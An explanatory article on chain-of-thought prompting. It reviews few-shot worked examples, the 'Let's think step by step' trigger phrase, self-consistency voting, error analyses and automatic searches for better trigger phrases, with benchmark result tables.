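# Chain-of-thought prompting: trigger phrases and complex worked examples

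## Prompting a language model to show its reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. It changes only the model's input, not the model itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems, with the reasoning written out, before the question. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the solved problems with a short phrase, "Let's think step by step", which raised scores a lot by itself. Later that year, in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) found that solved problems with more steps generally work better.

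### Tokens, prompts and examples

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Training also involves predicting the next token. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the right answer at each point in training was the next token in the original text.

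A language model continues the text in its prompt. If the model has only been trained to continue text, an instruction works by making the desired response a likely continuation, which it sometimes fails to do. Reynolds and McDonell describe a prompt that asks for a translation into English and then gives a French sentence. The most common failure was that the model wrote another French sentence instead of translating the first.

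Zero-shot prompting gives the model a question or an instruction with no solved examples, while few-shot prompting places a few solved examples before the question. The terms come from the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), where a few-shot prompt typically had 10 to 100 examples. When the examples include written reasoning, a prompt often has about eight. The examples don't permanently change the model, so each new prompt has to include them again.

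With greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should give the same output every time, which is convenient for comparing prompts. With sampling, it draws each token at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different outputs.

If a language model's first token has to be the answer, the model must do all the work in a single pass through the network. Reynolds and McDonell compare this to taking away a person's scratch paper. Writing steps first helps because each intermediate result becomes part of the text, and every later pass can use it.

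### One problem, four prompts

Wei and colleagues open with a problem about a cafeteria. It has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? The answer is 9. Their solved example concerns Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In shortened form, the four ways of asking look like this:

| Prompt | Text the model has to continue | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
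| Question alone (zero-shot) | The apple question | An answer straight away |
| Examples with answers only (few-shot) | The tennis-ball question and "The answer is 11", then the apple question | "The answer is 27" (wrong) |
| Worked examples (Few-shot-CoT) | The tennis-ball question and "2 cans of 3 make 6; 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11", then the apple question | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 (right) |
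| Question plus trigger phrase (Zero-shot-CoT) | The apple question, then "Let's think step by step" | Steps in the model's own wording, then an answer |

Wei and colleagues printed the outputs 27 and 9. The entries for the two prompts without examples show only the form. A worked example, or exemplar, is a question followed by its written reasoning and its answer. A trigger phrase is a short text that prompts the model to write out its reasoning. Kojima and colleagues introduced the names Few-shot-CoT and Zero-shot-CoT. Zero-shot-CoT, their method, also needs a second prompt to extract the final answer.

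The baseline is a direct answer, which has no written reasoning before it. The gain from chain of thought is accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy with direct answers, in percentage points.

### The tests

Researchers can learn very little about a prompt from one apple problem, so they score prompts on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Seven benchmarks are relevant here.

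- GSM8K, from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, whose standard solutions take two to eight calculations according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).
- MultiArith has 600 easier arithmetic problems that still take more than one step, such as how much fruit is left over when a school orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones and 9 students want one.
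- MathQA, by Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *MathQA*, takes math word problems from an older set named AQuA and attaches to each a small program of operations that solves it.
- MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, as *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes.
- StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that depend on facts the question leaves out, for instance whether a pear would sink in water.
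- BIG-Bench Hard collects 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater at the time of selection, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and the skills it calls for run from arithmetic to humour in the list that *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) gives.
- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts score 65% and skilled outsiders with web access 34%, by the account in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026); a hard subset of 198 goes by the name GPQA Diamond.

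Scores on these tests normally count only final answers, so flawed reasoning can go unnoticed. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led one model to correct GSM8K answers, and nearly all of them were sound. It is hard to get the right number by luck, but they found that bad reasoning was much more likely to lead to a right answer on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

### Eight worked examples

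For their main experiment, Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand, all short problems about things like trees, cars and chocolates. They used the same eight for every arithmetic test except the multiple-choice one. They compared this method with ordinary few-shot prompting, where the examples give only answers, and used greedy decoding. These are some of their GSM8K results, in percent correct, with model sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). PaLM and LaMDA are Google models.

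| Model | Direct answers | Worked examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |

(Fu and colleagues quote 58.1 for PaLM 540B instead of 56.9. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

With eight examples in its prompt, PaLM 540B slightly beat the previous best score on GSM8K, 55%, which came from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on such problems and a second model to check its solutions. Small models gained nothing or did slightly worse, and Wei and colleagues describe these models' chains of thought as fluent but illogical. They report that gains begin at around 100 billion parameters, but this threshold is loose, since PaLM 62B roughly tripled its score in their own results.

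The gain also depended on the problem. On MultiArith, chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Problems that need a single operation left little room for improvement. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on them with or without the reasoning, and GPT-3 175B did about two points worse with it.

Wei and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought prompting helps only because the model has more tokens to compute with or is reminded of relevant facts. They tried three altered prompts on LaMDA 137B. On GSM8K, the model scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots as long as the needed equation, 6.1% when it gave its answer before the reasoning, and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation. It scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with the full method. The scores are low because LaMDA was weak at these problems, but they show clearly enough that on GSM8K the steps had to be in words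 and come before the answer. On easier datasets, the equation alone brought much or nearly all of the gain.

How the examples are written affects accuracy, more on some tasks than on others. When two more of the paper's co-authors wrote their own reasoning for the same eight questions, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K instead of 14.3%. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%. Every version beat direct answers. On a toy task about tracking coin flips, accuracy was 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two team members failed to write examples that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote examples with which it solved the task perfectly.

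### An earlier hint

Few-shot-CoT needs somebody to write the solutions. A year earlier, Reynolds and McDonell had suggested that this might be unnecessary, because GPT-3 already had many procedures for working through problems and a prompt only needed to trigger one. They proposed the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They also saw that the model must not commit to an answer too early, and that the final answer has to be extracted in a usable form. They suggested inserting a fragment such as "Thus, the correct answer is" after the reasoning.

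They did not measure whether the step-splitting sentence helped, and the only scores in the paper are for translation from French to English. The sentence appears in a couple of printed demonstrations, one of which is wrong. Asked to find f(f(3)) when f(x) = x·x, GPT-3 correctly works out that f(3) = 9 but then concludes that f(f(3)) is 27 instead of 9·9 = 81. So the idea of a trigger phrase was in print in 2021, along with a fair warning about it.

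### Taking a vote

Greedy decoding produces one chain of thought, and a mistake in it can make the answer wrong. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposes a remedy called self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought for the same question, discards the reasoning, and keeps the most common final answer.

Take the apples again and suppose five samples. Three chains subtract 20, add 6 and reach 9. One forgets the apples bought later and stops at 3. One adds the 20 instead of subtracting it and gets 49. The votes are three for 9, one for 3 and one for 49, so the answer is 9. In symbols, with $m$ samples and final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the method returns

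$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The bet is that correct chains agree with each other while mistakes scatter.

With PaLM 540B and the same eight worked examples, the vote over 40 samples raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain's vote by the probability the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. Accuracy was almost the same (74.1%), because the model assigned about equal probabilities to its good and bad solutions.

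Self-consistency takes 40 generations instead of one, and it needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. Voting also can't find an answer that hardly any sample contains. A smaller model, UL2 20B, scored 0.0% on joining the last letters of four words, both with and without voting. Because self-consistency is separate from the prompt, a fair comparison of two prompts has to use it for both or for neither.

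### Models that reason without being asked

All of these results come from models that mostly wrote out their steps only when the prompt led them to. A reasoning model, by contrast, learns in training to produce a long chain of thought by default before it answers. One common method is to train an ordinary language model further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding attempts that reach the right answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025.

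The strongest models today are reasoning models, which write out the steps without being asked. The 2022 results, such as the 39-point gain for PaLM 540B, therefore don't predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help these models. Tests on current models are needed to show whether the older techniques still have any effect. A person writing a prompt has to decide which trigger phrase to add, if any, and which worked examples to show.

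## Adding a trigger phrase: the two-step procedure and its first results

Zero-shot-CoT calls the model twice, first to produce the reasoning and then to produce an answer short enough for a program to score. Few-shot-CoT needs only one call, because every worked example ends with "The answer is" and the model usually copies that ending. A trigger phrase gives the model no ending to copy, so Kojima and colleagues added the second call.

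### Two calls and a parser

The first prompt follows the template "Q: [X]. A: [T]", where X is the question and T is the trigger phrase. Because the phrase comes after "A:", it is the start of the answer. The model continues the text from there, and the likely continuation of "Let's think step by step" is a series of steps. Kojima and colleagues call this continuation z.

A program then joins the first prompt, z and an answer trigger, which is a fragment such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a short parser takes the first piece of text in the right format. If $M$ is the model, $x'$ the first prompt, $a$ the answer trigger and $\oplus$ the joining of two texts, the whole method is

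$$z = M(x'), \qquad \hat{y} = M(x' \oplus z \oplus a), \qquad \text{answer} = \text{parse}(\hat{y}).$$

In one of the paper's problems, Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbors and 5 from her older sister and eats 8 a day, so the candy lasts 16 / 8 = 2 days. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the paper's main model, gave 3 days as its direct answer but got the problem right with the trigger phrase. This table shortens the question and the reasoning but keeps the fixed wording exact.

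| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| First prompt | Q: Megan got 11 pieces of candy from neighbors and 5 from her sister. At 8 a day, how long will it last? A: Let's think step by step. |
| Model's reasoning (z) | Megan has 16 pieces in total. That is 8 for Day 1 and 8 for Day 2. |
| Second prompt | Q: Megan got 11 pieces of candy from neighbors and 5 from her sister. At 8 a day, how long will it last? A: Let's think step by step. Megan has 16 pieces in total. That is 8 for Day 1 and 8 for Day 2. Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is |
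| Model's completion | 2. |
| Parser's output | 2 |

For the direct answer, "The answer (arabic numerals) is" comes straight after "A:", with no reasoning before it.

The answer trigger depends on the answer format. Multiple-choice questions get "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and yes-or-no questions get "Therefore, the answer (Yes or No) is". The full procedure therefore varies slightly between tasks, even though the trigger phrase stays the same. This variation mattered little for Zero-shot-CoT itself. When Kojima and colleagues used "Therefore, the answer is" for every task, no score changed by more than 6 points, and the GSM8K score fell from 40.7% to 40.5%.

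The parser is crude. For arithmetic, it deletes commas and takes the first number, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. For multiple choice, it takes the first capital letter that could be an option, and for yes-or-no questions, it takes the first "yes" or "no".

Each output could have at most 128 tokens, or 256 with PaLM. On a problem about selling chocolate bars, text-davinci-002 started setting up algebra and hit the limit before it had calculated anything. The second call then produced $12 instead of $18. For most of the models, the program also had to end the output at "Q:", because otherwise they went on to write new questions and answer them.

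With current models, asking for a fixed answer format can replace the second call. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, used the same trigger phrase but also told the models to put the final answer in a box, so that a program can find it in the output of a single call.

### Twelve tests with the same phrase

Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models on 12 datasets, though not every model on every dataset, and used greedy decoding for the main comparisons. Six datasets are arithmetic. MultiArith, GSM8K, AQUA-RAT and SVAMP need several steps, while the easier SingleEq and AddSub don't. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA test everyday knowledge. In Date Understanding, the model has to infer a date from a short description, and in Shuffled Objects it has to work out who holds what after three people have swapped things. Kojima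 and colleagues generated the other two datasets, Last Letter and Coin Flip. In Last Letter, the model has to join the last letters of four names, and in Coin Flip it has to determine whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone.

Most of the results come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Kojima and colleagues gave the model's size as 175 billion parameters in a workshop version of their paper, but noted in the final version that there was no official figure. These are the model's scores, in percent correct.

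| Dataset | Direct answers | Trigger phrase | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 |
| AQUA-RAT | 22.4 | 33.5 | +11.1 |
| SVAMP | 58.8 | 62.1 | +3.3 |
| SingleEq | 74.6 | 78.0 | +3.4 |
| AddSub | 72.2 | 69.6 | −2.6 |
| Last Letter | 0.2 | 57.6 | +57.4 |
| Coin Flip | 12.8 | 91.4 | +78.6 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 | +18.2 |
| Shuffled Objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | +21.1 |
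| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | +42.1 |

The gains on Coin Flip and StrategyQA are misleading. Both tasks have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%, yet the direct answers scored below 13% because of the answer prompt. With a plain "The answer is", they scored around 54% on both tasks, which leaves a large gain on Coin Flip and none on StrategyQA.

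The phrase helped most on tasks where direct answers were nearly useless. On Shuffled Objects, with three options, the model's direct answers were no better than guessing, and on AQUA-RAT, with five, they were barely better. On Last Letter, an extreme case, the model almost never joined four letters correctly when answering directly, but did so more than half the time after listing them. It sometimes still made a mistake when joining them. For Lamont, Frederick, Lance and Esperanza, it correctly found t, k, e and a, but then wrote "tkaea" instead of "tkea".

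Easy arithmetic left little room for improvement, as Wei and colleagues had found with worked examples. Kojima and colleagues describe the gain on SVAMP as substantial but not the gain on SingleEq, though the two are nearly identical (3.3 and 3.4 points). It seems fairer to say that the phrase clearly helped on three of the six arithmetic datasets. The phrase made results somewhat worse on CommonsenseQA.

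### Compared with solved examples

A trigger phrase takes less work to write than a set of examples, so it is natural to compare it with few-shot prompts. Kojima and colleagues ran few-shot prompts on text-davinci-002, using the eight examples that Wei and colleagues had written.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| 8 examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
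| Trigger phrase | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| 2 worked examples | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| 8 worked examples | 93.0 | 48.7 |
| 8 worked examples, each with the phrase | 92.8 | 51.5 |

The five-word trigger phrase raised accuracy far more than eight solved problems without reasoning. Adding more problems of that kind would probably not have closed the gap, since accuracy with two (33.7% and 15.6% on the two datasets) was almost exactly the same as with eight. On GSM8K, the phrase worked about as well as two worked examples that included reasoning. Eight such examples worked better than the phrase on both datasets, but only when they suited the task. Badly matched examples did worse than the phrase.

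The last row combines the methods by putting "Let's think step by step" at the start of each example's answer. This added 2.8 points on GSM8K and nothing on MultiArith. Each few-shot result comes from a single run with one ordering of the examples, so the 2.8-point gain is weak evidence that the combination helps.

The phrase also improved PaLM 540B's results. Kojima and colleagues tried combining it with self-consistency, using 40 samples per question. The results in the worked-example rows come from earlier work by Wei and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

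| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 12.5 | 23.4 | 63.1 | 25.5 |
| Trigger phrase | 43.0 | 36.1 | 63.1 | 66.1 |
| Trigger phrase, 40 votes | 70.1 | 46.5 | 80.5 | 89.0 |
| Worked examples | 56.9 | 35.8 | 79.0 | – |
| Worked examples, 40 votes | 74.4 | 48.3 | 86.6 | – |

Voting shrinks the lead of worked examples over the trigger phrase from 13.9 points to 4.3 on GSM8K, and from 15.9 to 6.1 on SVAMP. Somebody who can draw 40 samples per question therefore loses fairly little by not writing examples. But about half of the jump from 12.5% to 70.1% comes from voting rather than from the phrase.

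The SVAMP result is odd because the trigger phrase alone added nothing to PaLM's score, but the vote then added 17 points. Evidently, many of the sampled chains were right on problems where the single greedy chain was wrong.

An average gain also hides losses. Kojima and colleagues sorted PaLM's GSM8K answers by whether each method got them right:

| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
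| **Right with the phrase** | 7.7% | 35.3% |
| **Wrong with the phrase** | 4.8% | 52.1% |

PaLM answered 12.5% of the problems correctly without any reasoning, and with the phrase it got more than a third of those same problems wrong. Some of these failures were a technical fault in which the phrase made PaLM output only line breaks, but others were real mistakes. In one problem, Marissa wants to average 4 miles per hour on a 12-mile trail and has walked the first 6 miles in 2 hours. She has one hour left for the other 6 miles, so she must walk at 6 miles per hour, which was PaLM's direct answer. In its written reasoning, PaLM divided the remaining 6 miles by the target speed of 4 miles per hour, got 1.5 hours, and concluded that she should walk at 4 miles per hour.

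### Model size and training

The paper's appendix has scores for all 17 models. These are the MultiArith results for the original GPT-3 models and three of the versions that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, whose names begin with "text".

| Model | Direct answers | Trigger phrase | 8 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 0.3B | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
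| GPT-3 175B | 3.3 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-curie-001 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

The phrase didn't help the small models. Five models outside the GPT-3 family, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, also stayed at around 3% or below. Their outputs make it fairly clear why. A trigger phrase can get a model to write something that looks like steps, but this is no use if the model can't carry them out. Given a problem about packing cupcakes, GPT-2 repeated one sentence about Todd eating 32 of them until it reached its length limit, and GPT-J wrote "Step 1" through "Step 25" with nothing after any of them. GPT-3 6.7B did better on a different problem, about 2 boxes of chocolates and 5 of caramels with 4 pieces in each. It wrote tidy steps but multiplied 4 by 4 and 5 by 5, and arrived at 41 pieces instead of 28.

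Kojima and colleagues conclude that the phrase helps larger models more. The bottom rows of the table suggest that training matters as well. The three largest models are probably about the same size, but the phrase added 16 points for the original GPT-3, 40 for text-davinci-001 and 61 for text-davinci-002. Models that have learned to follow instructions also seem to need fewer worked examples, since the phrase beat eight of them with text-davinci-001.

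Results from PaLM also suggest that a trigger phrase requires a more capable model than worked examples do. On GSM8K, the phrase raised PaLM 62B's score only from 7.0% to 10.5%, while worked examples had roughly tripled the same model's score. The phrase had a large effect only on the 540-billion-parameter version, whose score rose from 12.5% to 43.0%.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the minimum model size for chain of thought is shrinking as developers fine-tune models for it. In an early example, *The CoT Collection* (2023), researchers fine-tuned smaller models on written reasoning for 1,060 tasks and found significantly better zero-shot results on several other tasks.

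In recent tests by Ariel and colleagues, 29 open models with at most 35 billion parameters had a median GSM8K score of 91.9% with "Let's think step by step". When the researchers started each model's answer and cut it off after 16 tokens, the median was 25.9%. So models far smaller than GPT-3 now do very well on these problems if they can write out the steps. The difference between the medians doesn't measure what the phrase itself adds, because many of these models write out steps without it.

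Ariel and colleagues also checked whether the gain still rises with model size, using eight model series, each from one developer and available in several sizes. Depending on how they obtained the direct answers, the gain rose with size in only three or four of the eight series on GSM8K, and in six or all eight on BIG-Bench Hard. Size still matters on some tasks, but the steep rise reported in 2022 was specific to the models of that year.

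### How the reasoning went wrong

Kojima and colleagues read samples of the model's reasoning on MultiArith, covering 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Zero-shot-CoT, and 50 right and all 42 wrong answers from Few-shot-CoT. The reasoning behind the right answers was sound in 94% of cases for Zero-shot-CoT and 98% for Few-shot-CoT.

The two methods failed in different ways. With the trigger phrase, the model sometimes reached the right answer and kept going. In one problem, 15 people, 8 of them children, go to a restaurant where adult meals cost $5 and children eat free. The model correctly worked out that meals for the 7 adults cost $35, but then added the 8 children and answered 43. Few-shot-CoT, whose worked examples show the model where a solution ends, stopped at 35.

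At other times the model only restated the question. In one problem, 12 people are waiting in line for the bumper cars, 10 leave and 15 more join, which makes the correct answer 17. The model repeated the facts in the question and answered 15, without adding or subtracting anything.

With worked examples, the model's typical error was to miscalculate when it put several operations on one line. In one problem, Faye buys 2 country albums and 3 pop albums with 6 songs each, and the model wrote 2 × 6 + 3 × 6 = 24. With the trigger phrase, it calculated 12 and 18 separately and got the correct total of 30.

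These patterns rest on small numbers. The unnecessary extra step accounts for five of the 50 errors examined with the phrase and one of the 42 with worked examples. The number of calculation slips was probably about the same for both methods. Slips were 8% of the errors with the phrase and 26% with worked examples, but the phrase led to about 128 errors on the whole dataset, and 8% of 128 is about 10, while 26% of 42 is 11. Worked examples therefore mainly got rid of other kinds of error. The largest group for both methods was logical mistakes that the authors label only "more complicated", so many of the errors remain unexplained.

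*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) gives a somewhat different list of Zero-shot-CoT errors: calculation errors, missing steps and misread questions. The MultiArith sample had fewer cases of missing steps than of unnecessary ones (three against five), but these counts are too low for the two accounts to really conflict.

On CommonsenseQA, the model often discussed the options sensibly and then named several of them. It answered "(A) or (D)" when asked where David might be if he is watching nesting birds through binoculars on vacation, but the right option was C, a forest. The parser took the first letter, so such answers were sometimes counted as correct. On a question about what would satisfy someone's curiosity, the model's final answer was "A, B, C, D, or E", and A happened to be correct.

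Kojima and colleagues read 50 right answers from this dataset and found faulty reasoning, mostly of this kind, in 22% of them. Some of the wrong answers were defensible. In one, the model reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, so it answered "house", but the answer key says "child's room". The researchers take such cases as a sign that the phrase improves commonsense reasoning in ways the score doesn't measure. They may be right, but the score went down, and they didn't compare the quality of reasoning with and without the phrase.

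### Was the ability already in the model?

Kojima and colleagues titled their paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* because they think the phrase brings out an ability the model already has. The basic argument is strong, because "Let's think step by step" contains no information about candy, coins or percentages. If the model solves such problems with the phrase and fails without it, it must already have had whatever it uses to solve them. Few-shot-CoT couldn't show this as clearly, since the model might have learned the method from the examples.

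They go further and argue that the models are unlikely to be merely memorizing and have instead captured a general capability for multi-step reasoning. Memorization is indeed a poor explanation. The authors made the Last Letter and Coin Flip questions from randomly chosen names, so those answers were not on the web. GSM8K came out in October 2021, and the authors date the latest training data of text-davinci-002 to June of that year. A model that had memorized the answers should also have done well without writing any steps.

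It is less clear where the ability came from. OpenAI may have deliberately trained text-davinci-002 to produce step-by-step solutions, in which case the phrase would be triggering trained behavior. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that the training data are not public, but they say the published details of InstructGPT, OpenAI's family of instruction-following models, show no special preparation for multi-step reasoning.

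That reply is weaker than it looked in 2022. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, points out that OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on earlier models' answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. This used the same human feedback data as the InstructGPT paper but a different training method. Careful step-by-step solutions might well have received full marks, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many were in the training data. They could matter because in *The CoT Collection*, training on written reasoning improved results on other tasks.

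The original GPT-3 is better evidence because it had no instruction training, and the phrase still raised its MultiArith score from 3.3% to 19.0%. PaLM 540B gained 30 points on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on good answers can't explain the original GPT-3's gain, though it may explain why text-davinci-002 gained so much more.

That leaves the text on which a model first learns to predict the next token, which surely includes worked solutions, for instance in textbooks and homework forums. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents by how much each one influenced the models' responses to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The most influential documents often contained the answer for factual questions, but usually not for reasoning questions. Documents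 that influenced the reasoning on one problem tended to influence it on other problems of the same mathematical type, which suggests that the models had learned procedures from them.

Worked solutions may not be necessary. *Why think step by step?* (2023) proposes that steps help because each text usually covers a few closely related things. For example, suppose a model is asked about the climate of France's capital. Many texts connect France with Paris, and many connect Paris with its oceanic climate, but fewer connect all three. If the model writes "Paris" first, it can use two connections it has seen often instead of one it has seen rarely.

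None of this work studied the models that Kojima and colleagues used, so it makes their view more plausible without confirming it. Their results do show that large models in 2022 could solve many more problems than their direct answers suggested. It is harder to call this ability "general", because it added nothing on commonsense questions and depended on the wording of the phrase, which was the best of the 16 they compared. It has also become difficult to run more tests on the same models, since OpenAI's *davinci-002* page lists that model as the replacement for two of the four original GPT-3 models in the size study, including the largest.

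## Choosing the wording, and why some phrases work

"Let's think step by step" scored highest of the 16 phrases Kojima and colleagues compared on MultiArith with text-davinci-002. They sorted the phrases into three groups. Instructive phrases encourage reasoning, misleading ones discourage or misdirect it, and irrelevant ones have nothing to do with it.

| Phrase | Group | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
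| Let's think step by step. | instructive | 78.7 |
| First, | instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | instructive | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | instructive | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | instructive | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | instructive | 70.3 |
| Let's think | instructive | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | instructive | 55.7 |
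| The answer is after the proof. | instructive | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
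| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
| No phrase (direct answer) | – | 17.7 |

Every instructive phrase beat the direct answer by at least 28 points, and no other phrase beat it by more than about one point. With all 16 phrases, the model could write any text before the second call prompted it for the answer, so neither extra text in the prompt nor room to write raises the score by itself. The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little, since rewording the request for a direct answer raised the baseline from 17.7% to 22.7%.

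The most informative entry is "First,", which comes from a prompt for controlling robots. It doesn't mention thinking or steps, yet the model solved only eight fewer of the 600 problems with it than with the best phrase. A model that continues text will usually follow "First," with a step. Two of the instructive phrases that contain "step by step" did worse than "Let's think about this logically," so those words don't guarantee a better score. The sentence that Reynolds and McDonell proposed in 2021 without measuring it was tested here and scored 72.2%.

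The low score for "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer" is hard to interpret, because the model could have skipped the reasoning, or it could have reasoned well and then given a wrong answer as instructed.

Results from one dataset and one model can't show whether the ranking holds elsewhere. Kojima and colleagues also first compared nine phrases on the same questions, adding the misleading and irrelevant ones a few months later. The highest of nine such scores usually slightly overstates how well the phrase works. The winner's results on other datasets and on PaLM show that it works, but not that it is the best phrase. Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically.

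### Searching for a phrase by machine

Later in 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues) introduced a search method called Automatic Prompt Engineer. The method gives a language model some inputs with their correct outputs and has it generate instructions that could produce those outputs from the inputs. It then scores each instruction on a random subset of the training examples and keeps the best ones. It can also have the model write variations on these and repeat the process, but that helped only a little, so the standard version generates 50 instructions and skips this step.

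For trigger phrases, they changed the goal of the search. They had text-davinci-002 answer questions with "Let's think step by step" and threw away every answer that was wrong. Then they looked for a phrase, starting with "Let's", that made the remaining chains of thought as probable as possible. If $q_i$ is a question, $z_i$ the correct chain of thought for it and $t$ a candidate phrase, the search looks for

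$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_i \log P(z_i \mid q_i, t).$$

The old phrase had produced all of these chains, so this score favors phrases that lead to the same kind of text. It isn't surprising, then, that the new phrase reads like a paraphrase of the old one: "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..." It scored 82.0% on MultiArith, up 3.3 points, and 43.0% on GSM8K, up 2.3 points. Those gains amount to about 20 problems on MultiArith and 30 on GSM8K, and either one alone could be luck.

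Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, searched for accuracy directly. In their method, OPRO (short for "Optimization by PROmpting"), one model writes phrases and another answers questions with them, though the same model can do both jobs. A round has four steps:

1. A program builds a prompt from the 20 best phrases so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, and three training questions that show where the phrase will go.
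2. The writing model receives this prompt eight times and proposes a new phrase each time.
3. The answering model tries each new phrase on a fixed 3.5% of GSM8K's training questions, about 260 problems.
4. The program adds the new phrases and their scores to the list, and the next round begins.

A search ran for up to 200 rounds, so it could try up to 1,600 phrases. Yang and colleagues then used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions to evaluate the phrases it found.

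Most of the improvement in the main search came in the first six rounds. The search started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% in round 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% in round 6. The eventual winner, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% but didn't appear until round 107.

The next table shows test scores for two Google models. PaLM 2-L was trained only to continue text, and the phrase came at the start of its answer. Text-bison was also trained to follow instructions. Its phrase came before the question, except in the last row, where it came after.

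| Phrase | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Let's solve the problem. | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| The phrase from Zhou and colleagues | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 | – |
| Break this down. | 79.9 | – |
| Let's work through this problem step-by-step: | – | 68.5 |

The search clearly improved PaLM 2-L's score. But there is no reason to credit the words "take a deep breath", because the model answered only about four fewer questions correctly with "Break this down."

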